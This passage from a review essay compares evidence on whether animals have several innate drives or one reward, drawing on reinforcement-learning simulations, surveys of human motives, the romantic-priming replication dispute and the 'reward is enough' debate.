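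Another limit called for almost the opposite reward. In a third world, the short route to some worms led through a dark room of two squares that the agent could not tell apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and leaving it on the same side, because it expected to come out on the other side some of the time. The best reward function included a penalty for being in situations the agent predicted poorly. With this function, the agent took the long way round and ate more than six times as much. The function also needed a small reward for rarely tried actions, because a new agent predicts badly everywhere and might otherwise avoid everything.

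The same reward function, with the same weights, more than doubled the food the agent got in a world where a large fan blew the agent away from the worm. So a reward that makes up for an agent's weakness can be useful in more than one environment, as an innate drive would have to be.

These results suggest that an animal may have several drives because it has several weaknesses. A bird with a poor memory does better if it likes places it has not visited recently, and an agent that misunderstands part of its world does better if it dislikes unpredictable places. However, evolution could instead improve the bird's memory. The experiments show how much an extra reward helps a given agent, but not whether selection would add the reward or remove the weakness.

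The researchers also built most of these worlds to expose a particular weakness, so large gains are not surprising. They tried one standard problem they had not designed, in which a program has to swing up the tip of a two-jointed arm. Adding a reward for the tip's height helped every version of the program except the one that distinguished the fewest positions.

### Agents rewarded for fitness itself

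Other researchers have trained agents on a single reward for fitness. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated agents that gather food, attack one another, reproduce and die on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. An agent has to eat one unit of food per step, can reproduce once it has stored enough, and lives for about 50 steps at most. On each step, agent *i* receives the reward

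r(i) = the sum of k(i, j) over all living agents j

where k(i, j) is the share of genes that *i* and *j* have in common. An agent therefore receives 1 for being alive, 1 for each living clone and 0.5 for each relative with half its genes. When it dies, it receives a final reward for all the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later steps counting for less.

In an asexual version of this world, the agents first learned to survive and then to reproduce. Next they learned to recognise their relatives and stopped attacking them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on half of their stored food. When the researchers prevented attacks within one family, that family ended up smaller, so the sacrifices helped its genes to spread.

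A single reward for fitness can thus produce varied behaviour, including sacrifice for relatives. But these agents had information that no animal has. Each agent could see how closely it was related to its neighbours and how large its family was. The simulator also counted the copies of its genes on every step and estimated how many would exist after its death. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is possible only in a simulation.

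The neural networks that controlled the agents also kept what they had learned from one life to the next, whereas an animal's young have to start again. The networks learned from 400 simulated worlds at once. Robson's argument therefore does not apply to these agents, because their networks learned from far more births than any animal could have.

Even with these advantages, the gene count gave slow feedback. A family that is bad at gathering food takes some time to lose members, so its reward falls long after its mistakes. To speed up training, Abrantes and colleagues often used a reward they call "sugary", which depended on the food that an agent and its relatives collected. The agents went through the same four stages with either reward, but their progress was less steady with the gene count. The researchers consider the gene count the more correct goal and the food reward almost equivalent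 in such a simple world. Yet they often used food as a proxy for fitness because it provides feedback sooner, a reason that Robson and other economists had also given.

The agents trained on the gene count also did better than agents produced by a standard evolutionary algorithm, and drove them to extinction when the two kinds shared a world. That algorithm adjusted behaviour using only the result of a whole simulation, and it was not designed for competing agents. The researchers did not include agents with separate innate rewards for food, safety and reproduction, so they could not tell whether several drives are better than one reward for fitness.

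Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) studied a much simpler case in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can give up *c* so that the other gains *b*. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus *h* times the other player's payoff, where *h* was the share of genes they had in common. If *c* is 1, *b* is 2 and *h* is 3/4, helping takes 1 from an agent's reward and adds 1.5 through its relative's payoff.

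Agents that could tell their opponents apart learned to help those for whom *c* was less than *h* × *b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the reward for relatives' payoffs, no agent helped. In a second experiment, agents could not recognise their opponents, but they still cooperated more when they mostly met relatives. Living among relatives can thus partly replace the ability to recognise them.

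These agents learned their exact payoffs after every round, and they did not have to find food or wait for offspring. The experiments therefore show what a reward for inclusive fitness would lead to, but not whether an animal could learn from one. For future work, Rosseau and colleagues propose a reward that counts gene copies in a richer world, like that of Abrantes and colleagues.

### Evolving a concern for others

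In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved rewards for games in which selfish behaviour hurts everyone. In Cleanup, five players collect apples, but the apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick them all will have none later. When the players cared only about their own apples, they collected almost none in Cleanup and quickly stripped the field in Harvest.

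The researchers then gave each player a second reward, calculated by a small neural network from how many apples every player had recently collected. They evolved these reward networks in a separate population from the networks that chose the players' actions. In each game, the five players had different action networks but shared one reward network. The researchers selected action networks by each player's own score and reward networks by the group's total score. With this setup, the players learned to cooperate in both games.

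The result depended on the players sharing a reward network. When each player had its own and selection favoured individual success, the extra reward did not help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Players with individual reward networks did cooperate when the researchers put the most cooperative players in the same games.

Keeping the two populations separate also made good reward networks easier to identify, because each network worked with many combinations of players and its average score depended less on who they were. Sexual reproduction similarly tests each gene in many combinations. But five unrelated animals do not normally share one reward system that succeeds or fails with the group. Wang and colleagues suggest that in humans, a shared reward network might represent a cultural norm.

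The evolved networks also differed between the two games. The researchers interpret the Cleanup network as a simple pleasure in other players' success, while Harvest seems to have required something more complex, perhaps to stop players from taking too many apples. In both games, the researchers fixed a reward for apples in advance and evolution added a concern for others, so the experiment does not explain where the apple reward came from.

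### Several inputs, one reward

Each of these agents receives a single number as its reward on each step. Wang and colleagues add the evolved reward to the reward for apples, and Sorg and colleagues add their bonuses and penalties to the reward for eating. The agents resemble the robot described earlier that combined its needs for fuel and cooling on one scale. The experiments support the idea that several innate signals are useful, but none gave an agent one learning system for food and another for water, so they provide no evidence about whether those signals need separate learners.

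It is also hard to say how many drives the best agent in Hungry-Thirsty has. Thirst lowers its reward by 0.04 when the agent is hungry but raises it by 0.5 when the agent is fed. If the agent had separate rewards for food and water and added them together, thirst would change the total by the same amount in both cases. The 0.5 increase may be an accident, since it rarely affected the agent, but the search never required the two needs to have separate rewards.

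The simulations included only two needs, food and water. Each need was either present or absent, which gave four combinations, so the researchers could try thousands of ways to assign a number to each combination. Ten such needs would have 1,024 combinations, and selection would have great difficulty adjusting a separate number for each one. Ten drives that add up would require only ten numbers. That might be a reason for evolution to keep drives separate, but a world with only two needs is too small to test it.

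## 2010 to 2022: lists of fundamental human motives and how they were tested

The agents in Hungry-Thirsty were designed with two needs, but psychologists have had to work out how many motives people have, and they have never agreed. In 2013 the behavioural scientists Robert Aunger and Valerie Curtis compared 20 of the best-known lists, which ranged from three motives to 44. Only five motives (affiliation, curiosity, self-assertion, sex and nurture) appeared on most of the lists, and about a third appeared on just one.

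The lists are flawed partly because of how psychologists made them. Abraham Maslow drew his largely from biographies of famous people, and others sorted the words people use to describe themselves. Such methods can easily become circular, as when a psychologist explains fighting by an aggression drive but the only evidence for the drive is that people fight. Evolutionary psychologists have tried to avoid this by starting from the problems our ancestors had to solve.

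### From problems to motives

If a problem such as avoiding infection came up in nearly every generation and took goal-directed behaviour to solve, selection may have favoured a motive for it. To decide which problems need separate motives, these psychologists apply Cosmides and Tooby's argument that what counts as success in one problem may not count as success in another. Running away works against an attacker but not against spoiled meat, so fear and disgust may be separate.

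Douglas Kenrick, Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues used this reasoning in 2010 to rebuild Maslow's pyramid of needs. *Linking individual differences in satisfaction with each of Maslow's needs* describes the original pyramid as rising from bodily needs through safety, love and belonging, and self-esteem to self-actualisation, the realisation of one's potential. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* explains that Maslow thought people had to satisfy the lower needs before they would pursue the higher ones. Kenrick and colleagues replaced self-actualisation at the top with three reproductive motives: finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for children. They also drew the levels as overlapping triangles, because later motives add to earlier ones without replacing them, so a parent is still frightened by a burglar.

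They removed self-actualisation as a separate level because creative work can bring status and mates. *Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of 565 people that gives this some support. When participants imagined pursuing self-actualisation, they connected it with status more than with any other motive. But what people associate with self-actualisation may differ from what makes someone paint or write.

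Aunger and Curtis began with a narrower definition of a motive, as something that makes an animal pursue a goal it can reach in a short bout of behaviour, such as a meal. Motives therefore lie between reflexes, such as ducking under a falling branch, and plans, such as saving for retirement. They then combined two tasks, surviving and reproducing, with three ways of getting better at them: improving one's body, surroundings (including relations with other people) or skills. This gave them eight needs, which they divided further to fit the human way of life. For example, they divided the need to gain the benefits of group life into the motives of affiliation, status and justice. Justice is the wish to punish cheats, which they think humans need because people cooperate in large groups of unrelated individuals.

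The result was a list of 15 motives. The method is more explicit than earlier ones but still relies on judgement. Two tasks and three ways of improving make only six combinations, so at least one must contain more than one of the eight needs.

| Behaviour | Kenrick and colleagues (2010) | Aunger and Curtis (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating, drinking, keeping warm | Immediate physiological needs | Hunger, comfort |
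| Avoiding attackers | Self-protection | Fear |
| Avoiding infection | No level of its own (a separate motive in later versions) | Disgust |
| Making friends, joining groups | Affiliation | Affiliate |
| Seeking respect | Status and esteem | Status |
| Making oneself attractive, having sex | Mate acquisition | Attract, lust |
| Staying with a partner | Mate retention | Love |
| Raising children | Parenting | Nurture |
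| Punishing cheats | No separate motive | Justice |
| Storing goods, improving a home | No separate motive | Hoard, create |
| Exploring, practising skills | No separate motive | Curiosity, play |

The two lists divide sexual behaviour differently. Aunger and Curtis separate the desire for sex from the desire to be attractive, citing the clothing, perfume and cosmetic surgery industries as evidence that the second is a motive of its own. But people can learn that looking good brings sex, affection and respect, so on Samuelson and Swinkels's account being attractive may need no reward of its own, and these industries could exist without one.

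Thirst poses the opposite difficulty because Aunger and Curtis's hunger motive covers food, water and even oxygen, all resources that the body takes in. But a meal does not quench thirst, and drinking has as clear an end point as eating. Thirst should therefore be a separate motive by their own definition, as it would be for anyone counting innate signals.

Aunger and Curtis report that their 15 motives match the ones earlier authors named most often, but the match is less impressive because they used their own definitions to reclassify the other motives on earlier lists. Anger appears on many lists, but they call it a tactic because people use it to win resources, protect children and punish cheats. They call autonomy a long-term objective, and they treat mate choice, which Kenrick had listed as a separate domain, as a tactic of lust.

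### Cues and trade-offs

In 2017, Mark Schaller, Kenrick, Rebecca Neel and Steven Neuberg proposed how such motives would work. Each motive should respond to its own cues, so that a coughing stranger arouses the wish to avoid disease and an angry one the wish to stay safe. While a motive is active, it should direct attention and judgement towards the problem it addresses. Someone worried about infection, for example, might notice a rash they would otherwise miss.

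The motives should also compete, because time and energy are limited. Effort that goes into finding another mate cannot go into existing children, who need a great deal of it. According to Ko and colleagues, human children do not produce as many calories as they eat until about age 15 to 22, while chimpanzees can do so by about 5. People should therefore care more about finding a mate when they are young and single, and more about partners and children later.

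### What people say they want

Neel and colleagues (2016) created the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory to measure these motives. It has 66 statements, such as "Caring for family members is important to me", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements form 11 scales of six statements each, which cover seven motives: self-protection, disease avoidance, affiliation, status, mate seeking, mate retention and kin care. The main sample was 1,560 people recruited online. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) summarises how the scales overlap with personality traits in predictable ways without duplicating them. For example, agreeable people are keener to belong to groups.

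Ko and colleagues analysed answers from 7,296 people in 27 countries. In every country, people rated caring for family and keeping a partner above finding a new one. This surprised the researchers, who had given far more space to sexual attraction in their textbook. They later found coding errors in the Spanish data, and their *Corrigendum* (2021) reports a gap of 1.62 standard deviations between family care and mate seeking. Men scored only 0.24 standard deviations higher than women on mate seeking. Even single people rated family care 1.03 standard deviations above mate seeking.

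This does not show that love of family is a stronger drive than sexual desire. The mate-seeking statements are about finding a new partner, and a happily married person may reject them because that drive is already satisfied. When Ko and colleagues pooled their samples, single people scored 1.21 standard deviations higher on mate seeking than people in relationships. The inventory also has no scale for the desire for sex itself, which Aunger and Curtis call lust. Finally, it is easier to agree that family matters than to admit to spending a lot of time thinking about how to meet dating partners.

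Ko and colleagues cannot rule out that people gave the answers they thought respectable. They point out that the answers were anonymous and that a separate group of 3,214 adults ranked short descriptions of the goals in a similar order. But the order changes with the question. When people considered what they would do to get as much pleasure as possible, they rated mate seeking about as relevant as the family motives. Ko and colleagues accept that people cannot report the evolutionary reasons for their goals, but they think people can report what is on their minds. In a 1950 study, for example, men on a starvation diet fantasised about food continually.

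Pick and colleagues extended the survey to 42 countries and 15,915 people, in one wave from 2016 to 2019 and another from April to November 2020. The first wave includes all 27 of the earlier countries, and many of the same researchers collected the data, so the larger survey is not an independent check on the earlier result. Most participants were easy to recruit, including students and paid online workers. Average scores were higher for family care than for mate seeking in every country in both waves. The gap was smallest in Japan before the pandemic, where family care averaged 5.34 and mate seeking 4.18, slightly above status and disease avoidance.

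The second wave took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it is a rough test of whether each motive responds to its own cues. Average disease avoidance rose from 4.02 to 4.61, about half a standard deviation and the largest rise of any motive. Status and family care hardly changed. But some other motives also changed, with parents' concern for their children rising by 0.39 and worry about breakups falling by 0.37.

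The two waves also included different people and partly different countries, and the second group was about four years older on average. Disease avoidance rose from 3.55 to 5.07 in Brazil and from 4.05 to 5.13 in the United States, but it barely changed in China, Russia and Spain, even though Spain had a severe early outbreak. Since most people learned about the virus from the news, a rise in disease avoidance could reflect what they knew rather than an innate response to signs of infection.

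### The dispute over romantic priming

To test whether an active motive changes how people think, which a questionnaire cannot show, psychologists used priming, in which participants see or imagine something that should arouse a motive and then do an apparently unrelated task. In a typical experiment on mating, one group rates photographs of attractive people and imagines a date, while another rates photographs of streets. In *Peacocks, Picasso, and Parental Investment* (2006), Griskevicius, Cialdini and Kenrick reported four experiments on romantic cues and creativity. Any such cue made men more creative, but women became more creative only when they thought about attracting a high-quality long-term partner. Other researchers reported that romantic cues made men take more risks or spend more on conspicuous goods.

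*Romance, Risk, and Replication* (Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues, 2015) examined 43 results about spending, risk and similar decisions from 15 articles. Small studies are less precise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. In these articles, the less precise studies tended to report larger effects in the predicted direction. This pattern occurs when disappointing results stay unpublished, or when researchers try several analyses and report the one that supports their prediction.

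The team also ran eight replication studies, and according to Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016), none produced a significant result. In one case, the original experiments had found effects of about 0.8 standard deviations on men's gambling and sexual risk-taking, but replications with about three times as many people found effects of about zero. The largest study, which was preregistered and had 650 participants, found no sign that romantic cues change how strongly men or women of any age avoid losses.

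Jill Sundie, Daniel Beal, Neuberg and Kenrick replied in 2018 that romantic cues work only in the right context. Most of the original participants were young students, and some studies had admitted only heterosexual people, while the replications included people up to the age of 60 and some who were not heterosexual. They also thought the replications had used weak cues. They analysed the pattern of significant results in the 15 articles and concluded that the effect was real.

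Shanks and Vadillo (2019), in *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed*, answered that leaving out the older or homosexual participants did not change their results. The romantic cues had increased people's desire for a partner by 0.41 standard deviations but had not affected risk-taking or spending. Shanks and Vadillo also cited their critics' own analysis, which estimated that the published studies had a power of 37%, meaning a 37% chance of detecting a real effect. Ten studies with that power would all succeed about once in 20,000 tries, yet nearly all the published studies had reported success.

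Shanks and Vadillo make the stronger case, though they have not shown the effect is exactly zero. Their critics had collected a wider set of 144 results, with an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. When Shanks and Vadillo corrected for publication bias, the average fell to 0.12 and still differed significantly from zero. They also mention a successful preregistered experiment by another team, and they did not examine the research on creativity. Psychologists still use the method. In *Men exhibit stronger sunk cost bias than women*, Dolan (2025) reports a new study in which men who saw romantic cues were more likely than women to persist with a bad investment. Given the earlier failures, this result needs a large independent replication.

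In the failed replications, people wanted a partner more after seeing the cues but did not gamble or spend differently. These results weaken the broader prediction that an active motive changes judgement in areas of life not directly related to it, but they give no reason to doubt that people have a sexual motive. Much of the evidence that fear and disgust change judgement in this way comes from similar experiments, which Shanks and colleagues did not try to repeat.

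### From questionnaires to innate signals

The main argument for separate motives based on the inventory relies on factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements that the same people tend to agree with. If people who worry about infection are not especially concerned about status, statements about infection and statements about status form separate factors. This is good evidence that the two concerns vary separately between people, but much weaker evidence that each has its own innate signal.

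Enthusiasm for chess and enthusiasm for football would also form separate factors, although nobody is born with a reward for either. A drive that is equally strong in everyone would form no factor, even if its brain circuit were ancient, because the method relies on differences between people. The method also finds only the motives that a questionnaire covers. The inventory has no scales for hunger, curiosity, play or justice, so it cannot help decide whether Aunger and Curtis were right to include them.

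Experience can also make motives vary separately. *Family support during childhood as a predictor of mate retention* (2023) compared three groups of Brazilian adults, with 438 people in total. Those who had an unpredictable childhood without family support scored lower on family care and mate retention than the others. The groups did not differ significantly on self-protection, disease avoidance or mate seeking, but the study had only 38% power for mate seeking, so it could easily have missed a real difference there. People whose relatives never helped them may have learned to expect little from close relationships. That would change those two motives without changing the others, whether or not the brain has a separate innate reward for each.

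Shorter questionnaires make the problem worse. *COVID-19 symptoms and compliance*, a 2023 study in China, used one statement for each of 11 motives and reported a reliability of 0.745 for the whole set, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2 between any two statements. The statements may correlate because some people have stronger motives of every kind or because some people tend to give high ratings, and one statement per motive is not enough to tell which.

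There is also no accepted rule for when to stop dividing motives. The inventory can yield 11 motives or seven, depending on whether a researcher counts its scales or the broader categories. *What Motives Do People Most Want to Know About* (2022) asked people about 11 descriptions of motives but reported on only seven, partly to keep the results simple. That is sensible for presenting a survey, but it doesn't establish how many innate signals there are. A researcher could equally well split fear into fears of snakes, heights and strangers, in line with Tooby and Cosmides's estimate of scores of motives.

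Aunger and Curtis hoped that neuroscience would settle how many motives humans have. They expected to find 15 distinct patterns of brain activity and cited a brain-imaging study that separated fear from disgust. But they also expected motives that serve the same need to overlap in their inputs, processing and location. They set no limit on how much overlap they would accept, so it is hard to say what finding would show that there are 12 motives or 20 rather than 15.

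A more direct test is to change one need in the same individual and see which goals become more attractive. Researchers can keep an animal from drinking and measure how hard it then works for water, food or company. Desires for status or justice are much harder to test this way. A person who works hard to regain lost respect may have an innate desire for it, or may have learned that respect brings friends, mates and money.

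## 2014 to 2026: one general drive, one weighted sum or several learners

A thirsty animal may also be hungry, and there may be a hawk above the pond. Its brain might add these needs into one reward or have a separate learner for each. Or it might have no list of needs and follow one general drive, such as curiosity. Since 2014, researchers have tried out these designs in artificial agents, but the dispute about how animals weigh their needs is much older.

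### Priorities or a common currency

In 1956 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that an animal with several needs can manage without a utility function. His imaginary animal wanders along branching paths and can see only a few steps ahead. If one place in 10,000 has food and each move brings 1,000 new places into view, the animal has about a 90% chance of seeing no food on any one move, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of seeing none in 100 moves. If it can go 100 moves without eating, it will rarely starve, even though it never looks for the best route. If it also needs water, it can wait until one of its stores runs low and then search for whatever refills that store, without working out how much water a meal is worth.

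The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston took a different approach in 1986. They measured all of an animal's needs in one unit, its expected future reproduction. Take an animal that can expect four more offspring if it survives. Feeding in the open would give it 10 kJ of food but add 0.5% to its risk of death, which costs 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 offspring. If the animal is well fed, the food might be worth only 0.01 offspring, so it should stay under cover. If it is starving, the same food might be worth 0.05, and it should take the risk. (A starving animal may also have less to lose. If it can expect only two more offspring, the same risk costs it 0.01.)

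A biologist can use McNamara and Houston's common currency to work out what an animal ought to do, but the animal need not calculate it. A rule like Simon's, "stay under cover unless energy is low", leads to the right choice in both cases. The rule goes wrong when the amounts change. A patch with 100 kJ might be worth 0.08 offspring to the well-fed animal, enough to justify the risk, but an animal following the rule would ignore it.

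The philosopher David Spurrett bases his case for a common currency on losses like this one. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), he points out that actions differ in the energy, water, time and danger they involve as well as in their benefits, and that an animal with fixed priorities will miss gains it could have made. He accepts that fixed priorities sometimes work well. Some sea slugs eat almost anything, including their own eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that stops them from eating, so they don't have to compare the value of a meal with the value of their young. Other choices are harder to settle this way. Herring gulls prefer some eggs to others by size, shape, colour and position, and any animal that switches between foraging and defence needs some way to decide when a threat is serious enough. Spurrett therefore expects selection to favour a common currency in animals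 that can do many things in a complex environment, provided that their brains can calculate the values efficiently.

An experiment by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover (1996) resembles the test that would distinguish the two robots in the first section. They let rats choose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, which rats find rewarding. According to Spurrett, the rats traded one off against the other, even when one option included both. They behaved like the robot that adds its needs together, and Shizgal and Conover concluded that a brain must compare all its options on one scale. Spurrett rightly does not go that far, because sugar and brain stimulation may have more in common than food and safety do. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) have argued that the brain may not compute economic values at all.

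### Reward as a fall in need

If a brain does use one scale, something has to set the exchange rate between food and water. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body. They assume that each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point. They then define an animal's total drive as

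D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of one quantity, h₁* is its set point, and *n* and *m* are constants. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces D. (This total drive combines the separate innate signals that the rest of this report calls drives.)

If *n* and *m* are both 2, D is the straight-line distance between the body's state and its set points. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5. One unit of food reduces the drive to √(4 + 16) = 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. One unit of water reduces it to √(9 + 9) = 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, so the animal should drink first.

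The needs also affect one another. If the animal had enough water, one unit of food would reduce its drive from 3 to 2, for a reward of 1. Thirst therefore nearly halves the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with experiments in which one need suppressed another, as when hunger reduces sexual behaviour.

They get a better match with animal behaviour when *n* is larger than *m*. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, an animal with only one need has a drive equal to the square of its deficit. A unit of food gives a reward of 7 if the deficit is 4 units and 3 if it is 2, which fits the finding that rats work harder for food when they are hungrier. A unit eaten at the set point gives a reward of −1. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same formula to the brain's dopamine responses to salt, which depend on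 both its taste and the animal's need for sodium. A fixed reward for every meal would not vary with need, and *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an experiment in which a simple reward for capturing food failed to make an agent regulate its internal state.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can. A version with separate time steps shows why. If D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount factor, the discounted rewards add up to

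D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its drive low afterward, especially in the near future. But if γ is 1, the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent could then come close to starving and lose no reward, as long as it recovered by the end.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. A reviewer of the paper found the explanation bizarre, because an animal whose body reaches 45°C cannot recover and so cannot make a round trip. The reviewer's own explanation, that animals discount the future because it is uncertain, is more plausible. The proof shows that discounting makes this reward work, but not that animals evolved discounting for that purpose.

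The theory is more convincing about behaviour that anticipates a need. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop became smaller over eight days. When the animals then received the signal without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early reduced its later deviation from the set point.

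The editors at first rejected the paper, partly because people overeat and take drugs, which does little to keep the body stable. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the brain has to estimate from taste and smell how much an outcome will reduce a need, since digestion takes too long. Saccharin is attractive because it tastes as if it contained energy. In an experiment they discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered water straight to the stomach.

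Homeostatic reinforcement learning also covers only some of an animal's needs. Food, water and warmth have set points, but it is much less clear what the set point for mates or offspring would be. The formula would need extra terms for sex and care of young, and the state of the body does not supply the weights for those terms.

### A learner for each need

Keramati and Gutkin's agent combines its needs into one number and learns from that number. The alternative is to give each need its own learner and combine the learners' outputs when the agent acts. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs.

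Their agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different place. An agent could see how much of each resource was in its own square and the eight around it, and could sense its internal level of each. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step, so an agent that settled beside one resource would run short of the other three. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

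One agent had a single neural network, which learned from the fall in total drive, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. The other had four smaller networks, each learning only from the fall in its own need. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable connections in total. The researchers gave both agents the discount factor that worked best for the single network, so any advantage from that choice went to the single network.

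The agent with four learners chose each action by adding up the values the learners gave it. Suppose the food learner gives "left" a value of 3 and "right" a value of 1, while the water learner gives them 0 and 4. The totals are 3 for left and 5 for right, so the agent goes right. The food learner then gets information about a place that its own values would not have led the agent to visit. Dulberg and colleagues propose that separate learners explore well because actions that serve one need also work as exploration for the other learners.

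The results fit this explanation. Programmers usually make a new agent act at random for a while so that it discovers what its world contains. The single network did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The four learners matched or beat the best single networks with only one random step. They also brought the internal levels to their set points sooner.

In another test, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through the agent's life. The four learners kept the other three levels steady, but the single network let them drift and did not clearly recover. The reward formula may explain part of this difference. A level stuck 15 units from its set point keeps the total drive near 15² = 225. Reducing another deficit from 2 to 1 would normally give the single network a reward of 3, but by the formula it now gives about 0.03. The separate learner for that need still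 receives 3. The experiment therefore changed the reward as well as the number of learners. A single network that received the plain sum of the four separate rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

The same team extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Agents with separate learners again explored without being told to, and they coped better with changing environments. They also kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute this partly to exploration and partly to more efficient use of the networks, since each one has a simpler task. They suggest these advantages could explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves.

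That is a large step from agents on a grid. The competition between these selves is also milder than the name suggests. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes them as independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action. But the 2022 agent added up its four learners' values, which makes sense only if a value of 3 means the same for food as for water. The experiments support learning about needs separately, which may have benefits similar to those of the modular parts discussed earlier, but they do not support doing without a common scale.

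### Whether one number is enough

Computer scientists have argued about a more general version of this question. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that an agent could develop all the abilities we associate with intelligence by maximising a single numerical reward. They accepted that animals have many goals, but held that one number can represent a weighted combination of them. Singh had worked on Hungry-Thirsty, where one number was enough to make an agent value both food and water.

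Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise. Suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places. The first has 10 units of food and no water, the second has 10 units of water and no food, and the third has 4 units of each. If food and water each have a weight of 1, the totals are 10, 10 and 8. If the weights are unequal but still add up to 2, the third place still scores 8 and one of the others scores more than 10. So no fixed weights would make the animal choose the third place, which is the only one where it could live.

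The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that one sum can serve several drives if each resource has diminishing returns. If the value of each resource is the square root of its amount, the first two places are worth 3.2 each and the third is worth 2 + 2 = 4. Hunger and thirst work roughly like this, since each mouthful is worth less than the one before. Keramati and Gutkin's formula has the same effect. The example therefore counts against fixed weights, but a single number can still represent the animal's needs if its calculation accounts for what the animal has already eaten and drunk.

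Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, in which no amount of one good can make up for the smallest loss of another. A single number cannot always represent such priorities. But an animal that would never accept the slightest extra danger in return for food would starve, so strict priorities are a weak reason to expect that natural selection would not have produced a common scale.

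They also argue that pain and hunger cannot share a reward signal, because pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. But a difference in urgency does not require separate signals. If touching a thorn reduces reward by 10 units per second and mild hunger reduces it by 0.001, an agent that adds both into one total will deal with the thorn first and eat later. Their description of salt is better evidence of several signals, since the tongue, the gut and detectors in the blood all help to control how much salt an animal eats, though these signals can still be added into one total.

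Their strongest argument is that separate learners can adjust faster when an animal's needs change. Suppose one valley offers 2 units of food and 1 of salt, while another offers only 2 units of salt. An animal that values both equally might learn that the valleys are worth 3 and 2. If its diet changes and salt becomes three times as valuable, the valleys are now worth 5 and 6, so it should switch to the second. An animal that had learned the food and salt values separately could work this out immediately, while one that had stored only the totals would have to visit both valleys again. This is a good reason to predict different rewards separately, but the animal can still add the predictions together when it chooses where to go.

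A more recent critique, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025), accepts that several drives can share one reward. Its title refers to a 2024 paper by David Abel and colleagues that questioned three assumptions of the field: its focus on modelling the environment instead of the agent, its view that learning is a search for a solution, and its view that goals are the maximisation of reward. Hamidi and Deacon think the real difficulty with the third assumption is that the body has lethal limits. Like Simon, they think animals mostly have to stay within such limits rather than get as much as possible of anything.

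Their argument draws on a theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023), which lists five conditions that preferences must meet before a single reward can represent them. One condition is independence, which means mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of the two is better. Suppose an animal must keep its daily risk of death at or below 1%. Foraging brings 10 units of food with a 2% risk, and hiding brings nothing with no risk. Foraging every day breaks the limit, but foraging on a random half of days brings 5 units on average with an average risk of 1%, so the best plan is to choose at random. An ordinary reward cannot make that plan better than both others. If the reward subtracts less than 5 units of food for each percentage point of risk, the agent should always forage, and if it subtracts more, the agent should always hide.

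The mathematics is right, but selection probably does not give animals a risk budget like this. In McNamara and Houston's terms, a 2% risk of death reduces the expected offspring of an animal with four by 0.08. Foraging is worthwhile whenever the food adds more than that, so there is no special threshold at 1%. Death also ends all later reward, so an agent that maximises one sum already has a reason to avoid it. Hamidi and Deacon add that organisms in different niches cannot be ranked on one scale, since grass is neither better nor worse than grasshoppers. That may be true of the products of evolution, but an animal choosing what to do does not have to rank species.

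Lethal limits do create a problem for learning, because no animal can learn from its own death. Keramati and Gutkin show that gradual warnings help. They simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point and didn't know which states were dangerous. Each step further away brought a small punishment, and in 1,500 steps no agent strayed more than 61 units from the set point. Hunger and cold give this kind of warning, but a hawk may give none, like the snakes in Samuelson and Swinkels's swamp. An innate fear solves that problem whether or not the brain measures fear and hunger on the same scale.

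### One general drive

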